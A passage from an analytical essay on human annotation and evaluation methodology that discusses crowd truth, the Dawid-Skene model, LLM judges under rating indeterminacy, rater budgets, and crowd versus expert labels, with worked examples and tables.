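An older family of methods keeps the assumption that Aroyo and Welty rejected. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene proposed a model in which every example has one true label that nobody observes, and each annotator has characteristic error rates. An algorithm estimates both from the annotators' answers. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, adapted this model to rank AI systems by human ratings. They calculate the probability that the true quality of a system's answer is at level c:

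P(c | ratings) ∝ μ(c) × Π π_r(c, y_r)

Here μ(c) is the overall share of answers at level c, and π_r(c, y_r) is the probability that rater r gives the rating y_r when the true level is c. The program multiplies these probabilities over all the raters and scales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose that half of all answers are correct. Two lenient raters each accept 90 percent of correct answers and 60 percent of incorrect ones. A strict rater rejects 20 percent of correct answers and 90 percent of incorrect ones. If the lenient raters accept an answer and the strict one rejects it, the value for "correct" is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.081, and for "incorrect" it is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.162. The answer is therefore probably wrong, even though two of the three raters accepted it.

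| Method | Credit for the answer |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 |
| Share of raters who accepted it | 0.67 |
| STABLEVAL | 0.33 |
| Dawid and Skene, most probable label | 0 |

Bonagiri and colleagues wanted rankings that don't change much when some raters drop out. They compared methods on MT-Bench, in which 65 people compared answers from six language models and were unanimous on only 16.6 percent of items. STABLEVAL's rankings were the most stable, and majority voting's were the least stable. On a dataset about abusive conversations, with 78.4 percent unanimity, all the methods gave the same ranking. On a small set of medical summaries, STABLEVAL was slightly less stable than the others. In simulations where the truth was known, Dawid and Skene's method came closest to the truth.

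Like Aroyo and Welty, Bonagiri and colleagues call disagreement a signal rather than noise. But they use a credit of 0.33 to express uncertainty about a single right answer, whereas under crowd truth the split vote would be evidence of more than one reasonable reading. Assuming a hidden correct label makes sense for a task such as checking whether an article supports a summary. It is harder to justify for MT-Bench, where Bonagiri and colleagues had to convert people's preferences between two answers into "correct", "partial" and "incorrect". They warned that their model could obscure genuine minority perspectives if applied where its assumptions don't hold.

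### LLM judges and forced choices

The same question arises with LLM judges, large language models that grade other models' outputs in place of human raters. To test a judge, developers usually collect several human ratings for each item, reduce them to one gold rating and count how often the judge matches it. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when a rater considers more than one rating reasonable but has to choose one.

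When raters must choose whether a remark is toxic, two groups with different views can both split about evenly. In one group, half the raters are sure that it is toxic and half are sure that it isn't. In the other, everyone thinks that either answer is defensible and picks one at random. Guerdan and colleagues proved that, even without rater error, such forced choices aren't enough to recover which ratings people found reasonable, unless the task is fully specified.

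People and models may also settle such cases differently. If the raters and a model judge all see both answers as defensible, but the raters choose "no" and the judge chooses "yes", the judge will appear to be wrong every time. Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters mark every rating they consider reasonable. They compared this with the standard method, in which raters pick one answer, on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial language models. Judges chosen using the standard method performed up to 31 percent worse than those chosen using the fuller ratings.

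Aroyo and Welty had already let workers tick several relations in the medical task instead of choosing one, but their cosine score can be the same whether workers agree on two relations or split between them. If 15 workers all tick both "treats" and "prevents", each relation scores 15 / √450, or 0.71. If 30 workers split evenly between the two, each relation again scores 0.71. Crowd truth would therefore rate a sentence as fairly unclear even if everyone agreed that it expressed both relations. *CrowdTruth 2.0* corrects this by using the share of workers who tick each relation, which is 1.0 for both relations in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

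Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, provide some direct support for the idea that disputed items are different. Professional writers produced conversations, and language models suggested the next turn at each point. Five people rated every suggestion for how closely it matched the writer's version in content and style, and for whether it was reasonable. Subasic and colleagues compared LLM judges with the most common human rating. A judge that answered yes or no agreed with that rating 75.5 percent of the time when only two of the five people had chosen it, 80 percent when three or four had, and 93 percent when all five had.

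They concluded that human disagreement measures how difficult an item is. Part of the pattern has a simpler explanation, since a rating that only two of five people chose is a poor standard for any judge. But ambiguity doesn't explain all the judges' errors, because even when all five people agreed, a judge using a five-point scale matched their rating only 63 percent of the time.

The weighting that Aroyo and Welty proposed penalises a judge less for items on which people are divided. That is fair, but it has a drawback for choosing a judge. Guerdan and colleagues' results suggest that judges can differ in how they handle such items, and giving the items little weight makes those differences harder to notice.

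## How many annotators, which ones, and how long labels last

Crowd truth needs many labels for each example, which is affordable only if the annotators are cheap. This connects the fourth and fifth myths, that one annotator is enough and that experts are better. Aroyo and Welty wanted to replace one expensive expert with a crowd of lay workers, so they had to show how large the crowd should be and that its labels were good enough.

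### When a crowd's answers settle

According to Aroyo and Welty, some sentences had five or six popular interpretations, too many for one person to supply. To see how many workers they needed, they ran the same 30 sentences with 10, 20 and 30 workers per sentence, using an earlier menu of 16 relations plus NONE and OTHER. They then charted how often workers chose each relation across all 30 sentences. The chart had the same shape for 20 and 30 workers but a different one for 10. In further experiments, the shape settled at 15 workers and did not change with up to 50.

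Aroyo and Welty judged the similarity by eye, from totals. Crowd truth needs a reliable spread of answers for each sentence, and the totals can't quite establish that because they could stay the same while the answers for individual sentences changed. The chart also showed that the menu suited these sentences badly, since OTHER was the most common choice. Aroyo and Welty thought they could not have learned this from one label per sentence, but they could have by labeling a few hundred sentences that way.

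Fifteen workers still leave a lot of uncertainty about a single sentence. If eight of 15 randomly chosen workers tick "treats", the share in a much larger crowd could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 75 percent. Halving that range would take about four times as many workers.

Dumitrache and colleagues later measured how much an individual sentence's list of ticks changed as each worker's answers were added, and found that the list was stable at 10 workers. This test is closer to what crowd truth needs, but the changes shrink automatically as answers accumulate, because the eleventh worker adds only one answer to ten. The accuracy of the resulting labels peaked at 12 workers and then fell. The researchers attributed the drop to sparse data, as only 149 sentences had 15 or more workers. They settled on at least 10 workers after removing spammers, and acknowledged that one could argue for fewer.

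### Spending a fixed budget

A team that can pay for 1,000 ratings could collect one for each of 1,000 examples or ten for each of 100. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), including Welty, compared these options for finding out which of two models gives more human-like answers. They pointed out that the custom of collecting three to five labels per example comes from work on training models, not testing them.

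No dataset has enough ratings to try out every combination, so the researchers simulated ratings. For each simulated example, the program draws a probability for every possible answer, such as 70 percent for "toxic" and 30 percent for "not toxic", from a distribution fitted to real data. The human raters and model A both answer at random with these probabilities, so A imitates people perfectly. Model B's probabilities have some noise added, which makes B worse than A. The simulation tests how many ratings it takes for a statistical test to detect this difference at the usual 5 percent level.

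The researchers fitted the simulation to toxicity ratings of online comments, to DICES, to offensiveness ratings from 21 countries (D3code), and to two questions about job-related tweets. They varied the budget from 100 to 50,000 ratings and the number of raters per example from 1 to 500. The table gives the smallest budget that was enough when noise made up 30 percent of B's probabilities, and the number of raters per example that gave the clearest result at that budget. Majority-vote accuracy compares only the most common answers from people and from the model, while total variation compares the full spread of answers.

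| Data | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: raters per example | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: raters per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for a wider audience, Korn and Welty (2026) concluded that the usual one to five raters are often too few and that reliable results often require more than ten. They also advised teams that score models by majority vote to add examples rather than raters. That advice partly conflicts with the essay, which calls "one is enough" a myth. In four of the five cases, a team using majority-vote accuracy does best with one or two labels per example, so "one is enough" is a sensible policy for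 that purpose. It fails when the team wants to know if a model reproduces the range of human opinion.

The large numbers in the last column need some caution because they leave so few examples. At 120 raters each, 1,000 ratings cover about eight comments, and at 240 raters each, 250 ratings cover a single tweet. This is enough in the simulation because it adds the same proportion of noise to B's answers on every example. Real models do better on some topics than others, and a test with eight comments would miss most of those differences. The best number of raters also depends on the statistical criterion. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the clearest test result, it was between one and eight for total variation on these datasets. They could not afford to check the simulation against newly collected ratings.

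An earlier study by the same team used numerical ratings and found that many more ratings were needed. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found that a test comparing average ratings needed at least 25 raters per example even with 1,000 examples, or 25,000 ratings in all. The two simulations used different kinds of ratings and different gaps between the models. Homan and colleagues also found that more similar models require more ratings, so no single number of raters is enough for every evaluation.

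Both simulations also treat ratings as independent, although one person usually rates many examples and an unusually strict rater affects all of them. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real ratings while keeping track of who had given them. In the toxicity data, where the same people had rated batches of 20 comments, keeping track of raters raised the budget needed for majority-vote accuracy fivefold. When they narrowed the difference between the models, they couldn't identify the worse one by accuracy on DICES, even with 50,000 ratings.

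### Crowd and experts in 2013

For the fifth myth, Aroyo and Welty relied mainly on the final runs of their medical task. In these runs, the two expert judges assessed the answers that the crowd and the two expert annotators gave on 90 sentences. A group's answer for a relation counted as correct if the relation was reasonable and at least one member had ticked it, or if it was unreasonable and nobody had. The table shows the accuracy figures from the essay, starting with the relations on which the experts had the largest lead.

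| Relation | Experts | Crowd | Experts' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose | .89 | .72 | +.17 |
| Symptom | .79 | .63 | +.16 |
| Treats | .88 | .81 | +.07 |
| Part of | .93 | .86 | +.07 |
| Is a | .88 | .82 | +.06 |
| Causes | .70 | .69 | +.01 |
| Contraindicates | .93 | .92 | +.01 |
| Prevents | .84 | .88 | −.04 |
| Location | .79 | .83 | −.04 |
| Side effect | .88 | .92 | −.04 |
| Manifestation | .71 | .77 | −.06 |
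| Associated with | .31 | .87 | −.56 |
| ALL (average) | .79 | .81 | −.02 |
| RANK | .98 | .73 | +.25 |
| TOP | 1.00 | .74 | +.26 |

The crowd is slightly ahead on average, but the experts lead on seven of the twelve relations. Without the "associated with" relation, the experts would also lead on average, by about .84 to .80.

The 2013 report suggests why the experts did so badly on "associated with". The judges considered it a general relation that should overlap with most of the others, so an expert who ticked "treats" but not "associated with" missed a reasonable reading. A crowd got credit if one of its 15 members ticked both. The gap probably reflects how people treat a catch-all option rather than how much medicine they know.

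The scoring also gives credit for correctly leaving a relation blank. On the methylergometrine sentence, the judges accepted three of the twelve relations: "treats", "prevents" and "associated with". Workers ticked four unreasonable relations and nobody ticked "associated with", so the crowd was right about seven. Someone who ticked nothing would have been right about nine.

The essay doesn't explain the last two rows, but the 2013 report does. TOP is the share of sentences for which the most popular relation was the correct or best reading, and RANK is the share for which the most popular relations were in the right order. Ranking is easy for two people who make few choices, so the experts' .98 may not mean much. Their perfect score on TOP matters more. The crowd's most popular answer was not the best one for about a quarter of the sentences, often because workers chose a relation between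 the wrong pair of terms. These results suggest that experts are the better choice for a project that needs one label per sentence.

Aroyo and Welty also reported that crowds of 30 ticked 91 percent of the relations chosen by experts, and that the crowd's most popular answer covered 95 percent of the cases in which the experts agreed. In their 2013 report, they gave these figures as 81 and 85 percent, from their initial experiments. They don't explain the difference in either work. The higher figures may come from a rerun, since they added definitions after the initial experiments and found that the crowd's answers then matched the experts' better. A large crowd can easily cover the experts' choices. If only one worker in ten would tick a given relation for a sentence, there is a 96 percent chance that at least one of 30 will tick it.

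The experts agreed on only 30 percent of the sentences in the initial experiments, when the options still included near-duplicates such as "treats", "treated by" and "may treat". Two experts could understand a sentence the same way and still choose different options, so the figure is weaker evidence against relying on a single expert than it seems.

Aroyo and Welty concluded that the experts' labels were not significantly better, although they reported no significance test. Their comparison also depended on experts to decide which readings were reasonable, so it can't show that expertise is unnecessary. As further evidence, they cited two tagging studies, one of videos and one of museum objects. In each, only 14 percent of lay users' tags also appeared in the professionals' vocabulary or documentation. This suggests that the public and the professionals look for different things, but not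 that either group labels better.

### Training a program on each set of labels

In a larger test on 975 sentences, Dumitrache and colleagues trained the same program on four sets of labels to recognise "causes" and "treats". The experts were third-year medical students who had just taken their licensing exam, and each sentence went to only one of them. The automatic labels came from UMLS, the medical vocabulary, without anyone reading the sentences. The table shows the F-measure for each set of labels.

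| Source of the training labels | Causes | Treats |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 0.642 | 0.854 |
| One medical student | 0.638 | 0.832 |
| One crowd worker | 0.483 | 0.811 |
| Automatic | 0.575 | 0.856 |

The crowd's lead over the students was statistically significant for "causes" but not for "treats", where the automatic labels did best. Even the lead for "causes" is doubtful, because the researchers reported the crowd's result at the cut-off that worked best on the test sentences. The students' labels had no cut-off to adjust, and a lead of 0.004 could easily come from this choice. The test also left out the most ambiguous sentences, so it can't show who handles those better.

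For "causes", labels from one student were far more useful than labels from one crowd worker, so expertise did help. The crowd made up for its lack of expertise by having more annotators. For "treats", the gap was small, and when the researchers checked the labels directly, those from single workers were slightly more accurate than those from students.

The two groups also made different mistakes. Crowd workers sometimes overlooked which terms they were supposed to relate. Given a sentence about "influenza treatments such as antivirals and antibiotics", some ticked "treats" for the pair "antivirals" and "antibiotics". Experts tended to read their own knowledge into a sentence, as with haemophilia. A crowd has the advantage that fifteen workers are unlikely to make the same mistake, but several experts would correct each other too. Dumitrache and colleagues recommended asking more than one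 expert per sentence but could not afford to do so themselves.

Cost is the better argument for the crowd. The 15 workers together cost $0.66 per sentence, while a single judgement from a student cost about $2. On these figures the crowd cost one third as much as the experts, though Dumitrache and colleagues put it at two thirds. Crowd labels were also available for all 3,984 sentences in the collection. Training on this larger set raised the F-measure for "treats" to 0.88 but left it at 0.64 for "causes".

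### Experts in current evaluations

Lay workers can't replace experts on some of the tasks that researchers now use to test language models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Experienced researchers supplied the answers. For each research question, four of them scored the proposals separately, discussed their differences in pairs and then revised their scores.

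Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Agreement rose to 68 percent for revised preferences held with strong confidence. It was 77 percent on the final test, which contains 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. Each researcher was compared with those from the other discussion pair, so the figures were not inflated by people who had persuaded each other. The best model matched the experts' labels 60 percent of the time.

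Baig and colleagues used only cases on which experts agree, which is the opposite of what crowd truth recommends. This makes sense for a test that needs a right answer, but the 77 percent applies to a selected set of clear cases. A single expert's opinion about an ordinary pair of proposals would have been a poor gold standard.

Many evaluations ask the less specialised question of which of two chatbot answers is better, and a team can hire either crowd workers or experts to judge this. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined how much the choice matters in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts had judged each comparison. The two experts disagreed on 50.1 percent of the comparisons.

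To avoid ties, Jha focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6 percent of these and chose opposite winners on 9.2 percent. Some of this disagreement may be ordinary variation between individuals. With only two experts per comparison, we can't tell how often a second pair of experts would have contradicted the first.

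Even so, both groups' labels produced the same ranking of the six models, because many of the differences cancelled out in the averages. This agreement was also somewhat lucky. Jha estimated a 28 percent chance that switching groups would change the rank of at least one of six models, rising to 86 percent for ten models and almost 100 percent for twenty.

The choice matters more to anyone who uses the individual labels, for example to check an LLM judge. All three judges that Jha tested agreed more often with the crowd than with the experts, by about four to seven percentage points. A developer could therefore make a judge look better by hiring crowd workers instead of experts. The result doesn't show which group was right. Lay people's preferences may be more relevant for a chatbot meant for the general public, but experts are more likely to notice a mistake in a pleasant answer.

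### Labels that go out of date

Aroyo and Welty illustrated the seventh myth with a sentence about Osama bin Laden using his construction company's money to support people fighting Soviet forces in Afghanistan. They wrote that annotators asked to find terrorists would have labelled him a "hero" in the 1990s and a "terrorist" after 2001. They had no labels from either period, and said that they were "only just beginning to investigate" this myth. They proposed continuing to collect labels so that a gold standard can adapt.

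A label may also need replacing because it was wrong from the start. One of the medical students in Dumitrache and colleagues' experiment decided that a sentence about the efficacy of clomipramine in obsessive-compulsive disorder didn't express the relation "treats". The researchers overruled this label when they compared it with the crowd's, so it is of no further use as an answer. But a label that reflects an outdated opinion is worth keeping with its date, because it accurately records what people once thought.

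A corrected error and a changed opinion can be hard to tell apart in the data. In Baig and colleagues' discussions, some researchers disagreed because one of them had misread a proposal, and others because they had different views of how well a technique would work. A researcher who notices a misreading and one who is persuaded by a colleague both enter a new score.

New labels collected years later will usually come from different annotators. Jha's two groups gave different verdicts on almost a quarter of the comparisons, even though public opinion had not changed between them. To show that opinions have changed, researchers would have to ask the same people again or recruit a comparable group, and for either they would need to know who gave the original labels. Datasets don't always include this. HelpSteer2, another collection of ratings that Jha tried to use, contains only combined scores,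 with no record of the individual annotators.
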